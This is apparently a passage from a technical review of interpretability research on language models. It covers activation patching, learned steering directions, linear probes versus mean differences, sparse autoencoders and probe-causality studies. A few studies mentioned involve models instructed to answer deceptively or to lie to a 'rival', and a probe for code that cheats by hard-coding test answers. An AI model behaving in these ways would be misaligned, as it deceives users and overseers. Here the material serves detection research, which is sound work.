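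The two sides agree about what the patches do, so whether to call the effect an "illusion" matters less than what a researcher infers from it. The patch supports the conclusion that GPT-2 can be made to favour the wrong name through this block. However, the result of −8% for the whole block is strong evidence against the conclusion that GPT-2 normally sends the position signal through it.

### Directions with a larger effect than the whole activation

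In the residual stream, the learned direction changed the logits more than the whole activation did. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain how a part can have a larger effect than the whole. Let Δ = a − b be the difference between the two activations, and let g be the gradient of the output score. For small changes, patching along v changes the score by

(g·v)(v·Δ)

The effects of patching each direction in a full set of perpendicular directions add up to g·Δ, the effect of patching the whole activation. Patching one direction can therefore have a larger effect than patching the whole activation if the combined effect of the other directions has the opposite sign.

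An unused copy is enough to make this happen. In the earlier example with two exact copies, the model reads z₁ and gives "are" a logit of 4z₁. Replacing a plural activation, (1, 1), with a singular one, (−1, −1), lowers the logit by 8, and so does patching z₁ alone. But the direction with the largest effect is (0.92, 0.38), which includes some of the unused copy:

v·Δ = −2 × (0.92 + 0.38) ≈ −2.61

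z′ ≈ (1, 1) − 2.61 × (0.92, 0.38) ≈ (−1.41, 0.00)

The logit falls by 9.7, because the difference in the unused copy pushes z₁ beyond its normal value of −1. More generally, if θ is the angle between g and Δ, the largest possible effect of one direction is

½(1 + 1/cos θ)

times the effect of the whole activation. If the model reads one of n exact copies, cos θ is 1/√n. With nine copies, a single direction can have twice the effect of the whole activation.

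A training objective that keeps rewarding larger effects will favour such a direction. DAS usually trains with cross-entropy, which rewards a higher probability for the target answer even when that answer is already the most likely. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on 14 language models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. At the last activation before the output, patching the whole activation has exactly the same effect as changing the whole input. DAS with cross-entropy exceeded that effect in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task, and its median effect in individual models was 1.6 to 3 times as large. When they instead trained DAS to match the effect of changing the input, the median difference was only 3%.

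They found the same problem inside the six smallest models, where patching a direction learned by DAS had a larger effect than patching the whole activation at 16,489 of 18,221 locations. When Qwen2.5-0.5B judged a film review, for example, patching the whole activation at a verb in layer 10 produced only 9% of the effect of changing the input, while patching a learned direction there produced 86%. Nearly all of the difference disappeared when the researchers held the later attention weights fixed, so the edit worked mainly by changing where the model attended. At 4,300 locations, patching the whole activation had no detectable positive effect, even in combination with another part of the sentence, but patching the learned direction did. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 4%.

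The excess also affects published comparisons. On CausalGym, a benchmark of methods for locating grammatical properties, the median score of DAS is two to three times that of patching the whole activation. A ranking of methods by effect size therefore partly reflects the training objective. Accuracy can hide the excess, because two patches that change every answer both score 100%, even if one has a much larger effect.

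Comparing the effect of patching a learned direction with that of patching the whole activation tests only the size of the effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz note that the misleading direction in the three-unit network passes this test, since both patches change the output from 1 to 5. Patching GPT-2's residual-stream direction has a larger effect than patching the whole activation, although Makelov and colleagues had good evidence that the name movers read that direction. A larger effect means that the patch did more than the model's own activations would, but the direction may still include the copy that the model uses.

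### Checks on a successful edit

Each of the following checks can expose some misleading edits, but none is enough by itself.

One check is to remove the unread component of the patched direction, rescale the rest to length 1, and repeat the patch. If most of the effect disappears, the edit depended on variation that the model does not normally read. This check is straightforward for the neurons inside a feed-forward block, where the block's output weights determine which dimensions are unread. In the residual stream, the researcher must first decide which later components to count as reading from it.

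If patching a whole activation has little effect but patching one direction inside it has a large effect, the direction probably creates a signal that the component does not normally send. Both patches should use the same token and layer. A weak effect from the whole-activation patch can be a false negative, because a backup or another intact copy may keep the output unchanged. Tanyel and Ayvaz therefore also patch the location together with one other region of the sentence and use the larger effect. They recommend reporting how much of the learned effect remains when attention is fixed.

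One check is to compare the chosen direction with random ones. If random directions produce the same effect, that effect is no evidence for the chosen direction. But a learned direction passes this check easily, because for small changes a random direction has on average only 1/D of the effect of the whole activation, where D is the number of dimensions. In GPT-2 small's residual stream, that is 1/768. A stricter check is to train a direction in the same way on a component with random weights, as Makelov and colleagues did.

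**One check is whether the edited activation stays within its natural range.** The misleading patch sets h₂ to 2, a value it never has on real inputs. The size of the edit would not reveal this, because a patch along one direction is never longer than the difference between the two real activations (here, 2.8 compared with 5.7). The range should therefore be measured along the directions that later components read. In GPT-2, the feed-forward patch produced a strong signal along the direction that guides the name movers, where the block's normal signal was weak. But a harmless departure, such as the mismatch between h₁ and h₃ after patching the working unit, doesn't invalidate an edit.

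A direction can pass all four checks and still contain an unused copy. In the two-copy example, patching along (1, 1)/√2 turns a plural activation into a real singular one and has exactly the same effect as patching the whole activation. The effect stays the same after the researcher removes the unread part and rescales. But the edit changes both the copy that the model uses and the one it doesn't, so its success doesn't show which of the two neurons the model reads.

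## Is the direction that detects a concept best also the one that steers best?

Patching along (1, 1) works in the two-copy example because it changes both neurons the way switching between a singular and a plural subject would. This direction is the mean difference, the average activation for plural subjects minus the average for singular ones. A probe trained for accuracy usually finds a different direction, because its weights also depend on how much the neurons vary among subjects with the same grammatical number. The probe's direction may detect the concept better than the mean difference but steer worse.

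### The best detector and the activation pattern

Let d be the mean difference and Σ the covariance matrix of the activations within each class, which we take to be the same for both classes. The diagonal entries of Σ are the variances of single neurons, and the other entries show which neurons vary together. A linear score w·z separates the two class averages by w·d, and its variance within a class is wᵀΣw. A good detector makes the first large compared with the second, so it maximises

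(w·d)² / (wᵀΣw)

At the maximum, a tiny change to w leaves the ratio unchanged. Setting the derivative of its logarithm to zero gives

2d/(w·d) − 2Σw/(wᵀΣw) = 0

Both denominators are plain numbers, so Σw must be proportional to d, and therefore

w ∝ Σ⁻¹d

This direction is called the Fisher discriminant. If the activations in each class are normally distributed, no other score, linear or non-linear, has a higher AUROC.

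In the noisy two-neuron example, d is (2, 2) and the noise variances are 1 and 0.01. The formula gives (2/1, 2/0.01) = (2, 200), the same 1:100 weights as before. Both neurons shift equally with grammatical number, but the detector gives more weight to the less noisy one.

The formula can also give a large weight to a neuron that contains no information about the concept. Let z₁ = a + e and z₂ = e + u, where e and u are independent noise with variances 1 and 0.01. The second neuron doesn't depend on number, but subtracting it from the first removes almost all the noise. The best weights are about (1.01, −1), while the mean difference is (2, 0). Moving a typical plural activation along the best weights until the detector's score is reversed changes it from (1, 0) to (−0.01, 1.00). A model that reads z₁ then gives "are" a probability of 49%, compared with 2% after the same reversal along the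 mean difference. Redundancy can't explain why the detector's direction steers less well here, because the activation encodes number only once.

In 2014, Haufe and colleagues published a formula for converting the weights of a linear probe into an activation pattern, which shows how each part of the activation changes with the probe's score. They developed it for brain imaging, and Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, apply it to language models:

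pattern ∝ Σₜw

Here Σₜ is the covariance matrix of all activations, with both classes together. Each entry of the pattern is the covariance between one neuron and the probe's score. In the noisy example, the total variances are 2 and 1.01 and the covariance is 1, so the weights (1, 100) give

2 × 1 + 1 × 100 = 102

1 × 1 + 1.01 × 100 = 102

The pattern (102, 102) has the same direction as the mean difference. This holds for any best detector. If π is the share of plural examples, then Σₜ = Σ + π(1 − π)ddᵀ, and

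ΣₜΣ⁻¹d = (1 + π(1 − π)dᵀΣ⁻¹d)d

The factor in brackets is a number, so the result is a multiple of d. The conversion also corrects the lopsided probes from the example with two exact copies. In that example, every entry of Σₜ is 1, so the weights (2, 0), (0, 2) and (5, −3) all give the pattern (2, 2).

### The mean difference as an edit

Pushing the plural activation (1, 1) a distance of 2.83 against the mean difference moves it to (−1, −1). This reverses both copies and lowers the probability of "are" from 98% to 2%. A push of the same length against the detector's weights moves the activation to (0.97, −1.83) and leaves the probability at 98%. The mean difference is the less accurate detector, at 97.7% compared with almost 100%.

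The two directions also change differently when we change units. If we multiply every value of z₂ by 10, its noise variance rises to 1, the mean difference becomes (2, 20), and the best weights become (1, 10), so the two directions are now parallel. To return to the original units, we divide the second entry of the mean difference by 10, which gives (2, 2), but we multiply the second weight by 10, which gives (1, 100). The conversions differ because a steering direction is a change to the activation, whereas a probe's weights turn an activation into a score.

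Sadeghi and Becker used linear maps to transfer directions between language models, with one rule for the probes that detect a concept and another for the mean differences that steer. Over 12 combinations of concept, source model and target model, the transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of the target model's own probe. The transferred mean differences kept 44% to 93% of the steering effect of the target's own mean difference. They steered less well in all 12 cases when transferred by the rule for probes instead.

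However, the mean difference includes everything that tends to change with the concept. In the earlier example, one neuron encodes the number of the subject and another encodes the number of the last noun before the verb, and they agree in 90% of sentences. Their mean difference is (2, 1.6), and reversing (1, 1) along it gives (−1.20, −0.76). If the model ignores the subject and chooses the verb from the last noun, this change lowers the probability of "are" from 98% to 5%, which wrongly suggests that the model uses the subject's number. The dropout probe produced the same false positive, but the ordinary probe avoids it.

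The mean difference can also fail to steer. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) tested a model of 2.6 billion parameters that runs the same layers four times for each token. Adding the mean difference between successful and unsuccessful answers did not consistently change how often the model succeeded, and neither did adding a probe's weight vector, though these were small tests. In another experiment on the same model, token confidence and simple features of the question predicted success about as well as the activations did. A plausible explanation is that a hard question both shifts the activations and causes a wrong answer, so reversing the shift doesn't help because the question is still hard.

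### Between the probe and the mean difference

Earlier experiments compared only a trained probe and the mean difference. Sadeghi and Becker cite work by Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) and by Marks and Tegmark (2024) in which the mean difference could steer better. On AxBench, a 2025 benchmark for concept detection and steering, the two directions could detect concepts equally well but had different effects when used to steer. These comparisons don't show whether a direction between the two would be better for either purpose.

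Sadeghi and Becker therefore tested a whole family of directions:

w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹d

where I is the identity matrix. The number λ works like an L2 penalty. As λ falls, the covariance has more influence on the direction, and as λ grows, the direction approaches the mean difference. The researchers measured λ in units of τ, the average within-class variance per dimension, because raw variances differ enormously between models. In the noisy two-neuron example τ is 0.505. At λ = τ the weights are in the ratio 1:2.9, and reversing the score leaves "are" at 67%. At 10τ the ratio is 1:1.2 and the probability falls to 4%.

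The experiments used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, at a layer a little before the middle of each model. The two concepts were truthfulness, using questions and answers from the TruthfulQA benchmark, and sentiment, using Yelp reviews. The measure of detection was AUROC on held-out texts. For truthfulness, the steering effect was the gain in the log-likelihood of the true answer relative to the best false one. For sentiment, it was the gain in the log-odds of positive words such as "great" over negative ones such as "awful", after the words "Overall, the experience was".

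A stronger push usually has a larger effect but also does more general damage, so the researchers compared all directions at the same level of side effects. They measured side effects by how much each push changed the model's predictions after 200 unrelated Wikipedia sentences, using the average KL divergence. The level was between 0.001 and 0.003 nats, depending on the model and concept.

In all six combinations of model and concept, detection was best near λ = τ, with an AUROC between 0.96 and 0.98. At the mean difference, the AUROC fell to between 0.60 and 0.89. Steering was strongest with λ between 10τ and 316τ. Directions with very small λ were not the best detectors because the researchers had fewer examples than dimensions, which made their covariance estimates unreliable.

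The table gives the steering effect at λ = τ as a percentage of the mean difference's effect. In the original experiment, the probe read different texts from the ones used for steering. For example, the sentiment probe read up to 120 words of a review, while the steering prompt contained only the first 24 words and the unfinished sentence. Sadeghi and Becker then repeated the experiment with matching texts.

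| Concept | Model | Original texts | Matching texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama | 21% | 29% |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 25% | 19% |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 64% | 130% |
| Sentiment | Llama | 76% | 22% |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 79% | 34% |
| Sentiment | Gemma | 100% | 54% |

With matching texts, the direction at λ = τ steered much worse than the mean difference in five of the six cases. The exception was truthfulness in Gemma, partly because removing the instruction before the question cut the mean difference's effect by about two thirds. For truthfulness, the direction at λ = τ was still among the best detectors. For sentiment, the best detectors were at 3τ in Gemma, 3τ to 10τ in Qwen and 32τ in Llama, so the table doesn't show how well they steered. In all six cases, however, the best direction for steering was closer to the mean difference than the best direction for detection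 was.

Sadeghi and Becker also tested ten depths in each model, which gave 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. For each, they compared the range of directions within one standard error of the best detector with the corresponding range for steering. In 59 combinations, the steering range lay further towards the mean difference, although it overlapped with the detection range in four. The exception was an early layer of Llama, where the mean difference did not steer towards truthfulness at all. Neighbouring layers of the same model are not independent tests, so this is weaker evidence than 59 independent results.

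The best steering direction was much less stable. For sentiment, a direction between the probe and the mean difference steered 27% to 56% better than the mean difference on new data. With matching texts, this advantage disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank to 31% in Qwen. For truthfulness, no intermediate direction was clearly better at the main layer, but some were at other layers. Rotating the activation towards the direction instead of adding the direction to it also changed the results. The evidence supports moving from the probe towards the mean difference, but it doesn't identify a value of λ that works in general.

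A direction's detection accuracy may be a poor guide to how well it steers. In Gemma, the mean difference had an AUROC of only 0.60 for truthfulness and 0.63 for sentiment, but it still steered the model on both. Sadeghi and Becker attribute the poor detection to a large component of the mean difference that neither detects the concept nor steers the model.

### Capacity, responsiveness and alignment

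The same direction can steer a model well after one text and fail after another. In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, Shafran and Geva (2026) examined why. They chose a set of words that express a concept and calculated how a small push along v changes the words' total probability.

Let J be the matrix of derivatives that turns a small change in the activation into changes in the output logits, so that s = Jv lists the change for every word. If word i has probability pᵢ, the softmax function changes it by approximately

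pᵢ(sᵢ − s̄)

where s̄ is the average of the logit changes, weighted by the words' probabilities. Let r be 1 for words that express the concept and 0 for all others. Adding up the changes for the concept's words gives the covariance between r and s, and a covariance is the product of two standard deviations and a correlation:

change in probability ≈ SD(s) × SD(r) × Corr(r, s)

All three terms use the model's current probabilities as weights. Shafran and Geva call them capacity, responsiveness and alignment.

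Suppose the next word has a 50% probability of being "is", 25% of being "are" and 25% of being "was", and the concept is "are". A push that raises the logit of "are" by 0.1 has a capacity of 0.043, a responsiveness of 0.43 and an alignment of 1. It raises the probability of "are" by about 1.9 percentage points. A push that raises the logit of "was" by 0.1 has the same capacity and responsiveness, but its alignment is −0.33, so it lowers the probability of "are" by 0.6 points. A push into a copy that no later layer reads changes no logits, so its capacity and effect are both zero.

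Shafran and Geva measured these terms for 50 concepts in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. They summarised how widely the output's sensitivity was spread over the activation by an effective number of directions:

(Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

Here Σ is a sum, and each λᵢ is the sensitivity, in squared units, along one of a set of perpendicular directions. If k directions are equally sensitive and the rest have no effect, the result is k. The median was 23.3 for Qwen, 24.8 for Gemma, 30.1 for Mistral and 47.2 for Llama, or about 1% of the activation's dimensions.

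The remaining directions may still have some effect. If 20 directions each have a sensitivity of 1 and 4,000 each have a sensitivity of 0.001, the effective number of directions is about 29, but the 4,000 weak ones still account for a sixth of the total sensitivity. The sensitive directions also change with the text, so a direction with little effect after one sentence may matter after another.

Responsiveness depends on the concept's current probability, not on the direction. If the concept's words have a total probability q, responsiveness equals √(q(1 − q)), which is 0.5 at q = 50% but only 0.03 at q = 0.1%. In the experiments, stronger pushes were limited in the same way. As long as the generated text remained fluent, about 94.5% of the probability that a push added went to words already among the most likely 2.5% of the vocabulary. Random directions showed a similar pattern, so the limit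 seems to come from the text.

Shafran and Geva studied alignment by calculating the best direction for a concept separately after each text. In most of the models, the best directions for the same concept had a cosine similarity below 0.2 across texts, and in early layers they were almost perpendicular. One text's best direction, when applied to a second text, kept at most about 40% of the alignment of the second text's own best direction. Fixed probe directions and fixed mean differences therefore leave out much of what determines the effect.

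A further test on 16,000 web texts used mean differences for steering and compared cases in which each term was high or low. Low capacity reduced the effect by 84% and low responsiveness by 95%. Low alignment could make steering suppress the concept it was supposed to promote.

Finally, they trained "causal probes". For each concept, they averaged the output's sensitivity over many texts and kept the directions to which it was most sensitive, 128 in the main comparison. They trained a linear probe as usual, but after every training step they removed any part of its weight vector outside those directions. A language model then rated the steered texts for fluency and for how well they expressed the concept.

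Causal probes had a higher median steering score than ordinary probes, by 17% in Llama, 23% in Mistral, 57% in Qwen and 118% in Gemma, but median detection accuracy fell from 93.8% to 90.4%. They often steered about as well as the mean difference, so the restriction mainly brought probes up to the level of a simpler method. It also requires derivatives through the rest of the model, which the mean difference does not.

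### How much of the gap does redundancy explain?

An accurate probe may steer poorly because it reads a redundant copy, but the two sets of experiments also suggest other explanations. Each one predicts a different result:

| Explanation | Measurement | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant copy | Train a new probe only on directions that barely affect the output. | The new probe is accurate, but edits along it have little effect. |
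| Noise cancellation | Train a new probe only on the directions that the first probe uses to subtract noise. | The new probe is at chance, but the first probe gets worse without these directions. |
| Correlated properties | Use texts in which the concept and the other property vary independently. | The probe direction or the mean difference changes, and so does the gap. |
| Context | Compare both directions with the best direction for each text. | The gap varies greatly between texts. |
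| Low baseline probability | Measure changes in logits as well as probabilities. | Steering has a clear effect on logits but little effect on probabilities. |

Low baseline probability can make all steering look weak, but it affects the probe and the mean difference equally when both are tested on the same text and concept. It also probably doesn't explain Sadeghi and Becker's results, because they measured log-likelihoods and log-odds. Context could cause the gap only if it reduces the probe's alignment more than it reduces the mean difference's.

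The success of causal probes is compatible with redundancy. A probe restricted to a small set of sensitive directions reached 90.4% accuracy, while ordinary probes also gave weight to other directions, which made steering worse. Those other directions could hold a second copy of the concept or help to subtract noise. The restricted probe's accuracy can't show which, because that probe leaves them out. One way to find out is to train a probe only on the excluded directions, which would be accurate if they held a copy and near chance if they only cancelled noise.

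Shafran and Geva's other measurements count against the simplest form of the redundancy explanation, in which probes mostly read copies that the rest of the model ignores. Ordinary probe directions had 37.6% more capacity than random directions, when they should have had less if that explanation were right. Mean differences had 26.4% more capacity than probes.

Sadeghi and Becker's side-effect limit allows a more direct test. A push into an ignored copy has no side effects, so a researcher can make the push longer without exceeding the limit. In the noisy two-neuron example, suppose that predictions on unrelated text also depend only on z₁. The push along the detector's weights could then be 71 times as long as the push along the mean difference, and both would change the verb equally. A completely ignored copy would therefore produce no gap in steering between the two directions when their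 side effects are held equal.

The probe directions had a cosine similarity of 0.25 to 0.46 with the mean difference. If the model had ignored the rest of each probe direction, the limit would have allowed pushes 2.2 to 4 times as long as those along the mean difference, but the actual pushes were only 1.3 to 1.5 times as long. For small pushes, this means that much of the rest changed the model's predictions on unrelated text without steering the concept effectively. Copies that the model ignores completely therefore can't explain the gap in these experiments. The probes could still have relied on a copy that the model uses for other predictions, or on directions that cancel noise in the probe's score but have other functions in the model.

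## Do probes of recent language models read what drives the output?

Researchers can test which parts of a probe's direction affect a model's output by splitting the activation into smaller pieces and separately removing those the probe uses and those the model uses. Two 2026 studies did this in language models, and both found pieces whose removal changed the probe's score much more than the output. This looks like evidence of an unused copy, but correlated properties and weak edits can produce the same pattern.

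### Sparse autoencoders

Single neurons are often poor pieces for this purpose, because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites an activation h as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here b is a constant vector. Researchers call each direction dᵢ a feature, and fᵢ is how strongly it is active. Training makes the sum as close to h as possible while keeping most of the strengths at zero, for example by setting all but the 64 largest to zero. Researchers then guess what a feature represents from the inputs on which it is active. The reconstruction is never exact, even though the dictionary usually contains many more features than the activation has numbers.

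An SAE also splits up the score of a linear probe, because w·h is approximately w·b plus the sum of fᵢ(w·dᵢ) over all features. A feature with w·dᵢ = 0.5 and a strength of fᵢ = 4 adds 2 to the score. A feature with w·dᵢ = 3 is better aligned with the probe but adds nothing when it is inactive.

### A truth probe in Gemma

*Decodability is Not Causality* used an SAE with 16,384 features to study layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The model had to label factual statements "True" or "False" after being instructed to answer deceptively. A probe separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98.

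The researchers ranked the features by their alignment with the probe, |w·dᵢ|, and separately by how strongly a tiny change in fᵢ affected the gap between the logits of "True" and "False". The two top-16 lists shared only two features, and the two top-100 lists shared 12, though both overlaps are more than the fewer than one feature expected by chance.

The researchers went further down both lists to collect larger sets of shared features. They removed a set by subtracting fᵢdᵢ from the activation for every feature i in it. Removing 16 shared features flipped 13% of the model's answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%.

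They also compared several sets of 16 features with removing the whole probe direction:

| Removed from the activation | Answers flipped | Relative change in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Whole probe direction | 18.1% | (removes the score) |
| Features contributing most to the probe's score | 17.6% | 40% |
| Shared features | 12.1% | 5% |
| Features most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 16% |
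| Features to which the output is most sensitive | 5.4% | 6% |
| Random features | 0.8% | 0.2% |

Removing the features that contribute most to the probe's score flipped almost as many answers as removing the whole direction. These features should have little effect on the output if the probe mostly read an unused copy. The researchers found them with a method that considers both alignment and strength, and they conclude that the failure comes from ranking features by the probe's weights alone. Ranking features by the output's sensitivity to them worked no better, so a feature's absence from that list is weak evidence that the model ignores it.

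A feature can also change a probe's score without carrying any information about truth. Suppose a feature has a strength of 5 on every statement and w·dᵢ = 0.4. Removing it lowers every score by 2 but doesn't change the AUROC. The probe-only features count as a second copy only if they separate true from false statements by themselves, and removing them doesn't test this. The two sets also differed less in how many answers they flipped on new data. When the researchers ranked features on half of the statements and removed them on the other half, removing shared features flipped 12.2% of answers and removing probe-only features flipped 8.5%.

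The flips don't establish that Gemma uses the direction to judge truth either. Removing 16 shared features changed 86 of 800 answers from "True" to "False" and only four the other way. Gemma had originally answered "True" 710 times, so it had more of those answers to change, but they also flipped at a higher rate, 12% compared with 4% of the "False" answers. Accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. Subtracting an active feature pushes the activation in the same direction whether the statement is true or false. The shared features may therefore support the answer "True" in general, which would make them a property correlated with truth.

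These results come from one layer of one model and one main probe. The researchers left out logistic-regression probes because the features with the largest weights depended on the penalty. With a strong penalty, only about four of the top 30 features matched those found with no penalty, although training accuracy stayed at 98% or above.

The same researchers also found a case where an SAE would have produced a weak edit. They used a probe that detects when code written by Qwen3-8B cheats by hard-coding the answers to the visible tests. The SAE's reconstruction preserved only 26% of the probe's average score. Removing 50 SAE features flipped 33% of the probe's verdicts on reconstructed activations, but only 2% on the real ones. If the model's output stayed the same after such an edit, that would be only weak evidence that the model doesn't use what the probe reads, because the edit leaves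 most of that information in place.

### Tracing the causes of a probe's score

In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) looked for the earlier computations that produce a probe's score. They replaced the feed-forward blocks of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B with cross-layer transcoders. A transcoder is like an SAE, but it predicts a block's output from the block's input. In the cross-layer version, a feature from one layer can also help predict the outputs of later blocks.

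With these features as nodes, researchers can draw an attribution graph, which estimates how much each feature contributes to later features and finally to a chosen number, usually the logit of the next token. Palit and colleagues made a second graph for the score of a probe that used the mean-difference direction. They worked at the layer where the average score for examples with the concept rose most steeply, because a later layer might only carry information that an earlier one had written. They then removed either the nodes that appeared in only one graph or those that appeared in both.

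The table gives the probe's score after each removal and, in brackets, how often the model's most likely next token changed.

| Model and concept | Intact score | Without probe-only nodes | Without output-only nodes | Without shared nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, toxicity | 102.5 | 41.3 (0%) | 101.8 (100%) | 36.5 (38%) |
| Gemma, truthfulness | 41.9 | 29.8 (25%) | 41.8 (100%) | 2.9 (67%) |
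| Llama, toxicity | 0.43 | −0.10 (0%) | 0.43 (100%) | 0.67 (78%) |
| Llama, truthfulness | 0.11 | 0.11 (0%) | 0.09 (100%) | 0.08 (17%) |

For toxicity, removing probe-only nodes lowered the score sharply without changing the most likely token, while removing output-only nodes did the reverse. Truthfulness was an exception in both models. In Gemma, removing the probe-only nodes changed the token in a quarter of cases and lowered the score by less than a third. In Llama, it changed neither. For reasoning, removing output-only nodes changed the token in 92% of cases instead of 100%.

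The separation partly results from how the researchers chose the nodes. Features with a large estimated effect on the next token belong in the output graph, so the probe-only group contains features with a small estimated effect. The experiment confirms that these estimates were reasonably accurate. But the toxicity probe in Gemma also depended on the shared nodes, since removing them lowered its score slightly more than removing the probe-only nodes did.

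The most likely next token is also a narrow measure of behaviour, so the model may use the probe-only nodes elsewhere even though they had little influence on that token. A typical truthfulness prompt was a complete sentence such as "The capital of Japan is Osaka." The most likely token after the full stop need not depend on whether the sentence is true, but the model might still use that information when asked a question about the sentence. The model's probabilities could also shift without changing which token is most likely.

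Some of the features that influenced the scores seem to represent properties correlated with the one being probed. One of the most informative features for truthfulness responded to the names of cities and countries, which were common in the dataset. The most informative feature for sentiment was about equally active on positive and negative film reviews, so it probably marked the text as a review. The toxicity score depended heavily on two first-layer features, one for expletives and slurs and the other for insults about mental capacity. A probe that relies on such features may score highly because of the words in a prompt, whatever the model does with them.

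### Errors that steering did not correct

A probe can also detect the result of a mistake without finding its cause. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* examined answers by Llama-3.1-8B to medical exam questions. The model answered each question ten times, with written reasoning. If at least six answers were right, the study classed the long wrong ones as "overthinking", because the model could usually answer the question.

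A linear probe at the end of the written answer distinguished overthinking from other errors with 71.6% accuracy, compared with 66.7% for always guessing the more common kind. The 71.6% is labelled "balanced accuracy" in the abstract, but the balanced figure in the detailed results is 62.3%. The probe detected only 34% of the overthinking errors, so the information could be decoded only weakly.

The study then tested whether 29 versions of steering along fixed directions could correct the errors, using 1,273 questions. Accuracy hardly changed. Steering did work in a control experiment on refusals, which makes a programming error unlikely. Across individual questions, the correlation between the probe's confidence and the effect of steering was −0.002, so the probe's confidence did not predict which questions steering would help with. However, the correlation would also be near zero if steering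 changed answers more or less at random.

The study's explanation is that the overthinking direction is entangled with directions the model needs for the task. About 88% of it overlapped with a general direction separating right answers from wrong ones. Steering along the shared part lowered accuracy by 12.1 percentage points. LEACE erasure lowered it by 3.6 points, while ten random erasures raised it by 0.3 points on average. These edits evidently affected something the model uses, which is evidence against the probe reading a completely unused copy. But the drop in accuracy doesn't show that the model uses information about overthinking, because erasure can also remove correlated information.

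The activation may simply have recorded, by the end of the answer, that the reasoning had gone wrong. At the end of the question, before the model had started to answer, a probe identified overthinking with only 54.4% accuracy, where chance was 50%. Adding a direction associated with correct answers would not necessarily repair the reasoning, and a fixed direction can't supply the right answer, which differs from question to question. The failure of steering therefore fits a correlated property or a weak edit at least as well as a redundant copy.

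### Robot control as a contrary case

*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) examines models that receive camera images, usually with a written instruction, and output movements for a robot. Linear probes predicted the movements from the models' activations with an R² of 97% to 98%. After the researchers projected out the probes' directions, the robots could no longer complete their tasks, which the researchers take as evidence that the models rely on information in those directions.

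These probes had an advantage over probes for truth or toxicity because they predicted the model's own output. A model must carry information about a movement to its last layer to produce that movement, although it could still hold an extra copy of the information. The failure suggests that the edit changed information the model needed. But the report of this test gives no success rates and no comparison with random directions, so general damage to the model could also explain the failure.

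This is a serious possibility because some of these models are easy to disrupt. π0.5, for example, represents each planned sequence of movements with 50 tokens. Replacing its activations with an SAE's reconstruction of their average over those tokens reduced success from 89.9% to 3.3%. A more specific test gives some support to the researchers' conclusion. Removing SAE features chosen for their relation to the robot's movements lowered success by 14 percentage points, while removing features chosen for their relation to a concept left it at 93%.

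The same models also held information that they did not use in the expected way. Probes on the late layers identified the kind of instruction (such as normal, empty or negated) with over 99% accuracy. But given an instruction not to do a task, π0.5 still completed it in 96.7% of 30 trials. It did use instructions on tasks where the same scene allowed several goals, since an empty instruction lowered its success on them from 92.6% to 5.8%.

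Grant and colleagues then replaced the instruction with meaningless filler and tried to restore the goal by editing activations. Without an edit, π0.5 completed the intended task in 12 of 150 trials. This rose to 113 when they took the average difference between activations with the real instruction and with the filler, and added it at layer 2 of the part that processes language and images. Adding a random direction of the same size gave six successes, and adding a direction for another task gave two. This is much stronger evidence than the projection test that the model uses a direction, although the direction did not come from a trained probe.

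The first attempts failed because they edited layers 9 and 13, probably after the model had already read the instruction. In a smaller model, SmolVLA, applying the same direction at all token positions failed in all 150 trials, but a separate edit for each position succeeded in 26 of 50. Editing at the wrong layer or in the wrong form could therefore have led to a false negative.

In the five models that take instructions, removing a single SAE feature had no effect in 28% to 92% of the combinations of concept and task, depending on the model. Grant and colleagues interpret this as redundancy. As with attention heads, distinguishing redundant features from unused ones would require removing several features together.

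### When a detector reads an unused copy

A probe that only has to detect a property can read an unused copy of it without losing accuracy, as long as that copy agrees with the one the model uses. If the two copies agree on 99% of test examples, a probe that reads the unused copy perfectly predicts the value the model uses 99% of the time. In a new setting where the copies agree on only 60% of inputs, its accuracy falls to 60%, even though it still reads the unused copy perfectly.

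Detection was still useful in the medical study, even though steering had failed. A probe for whether an answer was correct reached an AUROC of 0.61 on separate test questions and did better than five other measures of uncertainty. A system could use it to withhold doubtful answers. The AUROC had been 0.72 on held-out examples from the original data, and the study attributes most of the difference to a change in temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the model chooses its words. The drop shows that a detector's accuracy can depend on test conditions, but it doesn't show that two copies of a feature have stopped matching.

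In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) gives a language model a secret bit, 0 or 1, in its prompt. The model should report the bit truthfully to an ally but give the opposite value to a rival. The true bit and the prescribed answer always differ with a rival but always match with an ally, so a probe trained only on ally conversations could be reading either.

This is the earlier example of two exact copies with different labels. Let t be +1 or −1 for the true bit, let p be the prescribed answer on the same scale, and suppose the activation contains both. A linear probe computes

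w₁t + w₂p

With an ally, p = t and the score is (w₁ + w₂)t. With a rival, p = −t and the score becomes (w₁ − w₂)t. Training on ally conversations determines the sum of the weights, but performance on rival conversations depends on their difference:

| Weights (w₁, w₂) | AUROC for truth with allies | AUROC for truth with rivals |
|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | 1 | 1 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0.5 |
| (0.1, 0.9) | 1 | 0 |

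If the training set includes rival conversations labelled with the true bit, a probe must put more weight on t than on p to classify every example correctly.

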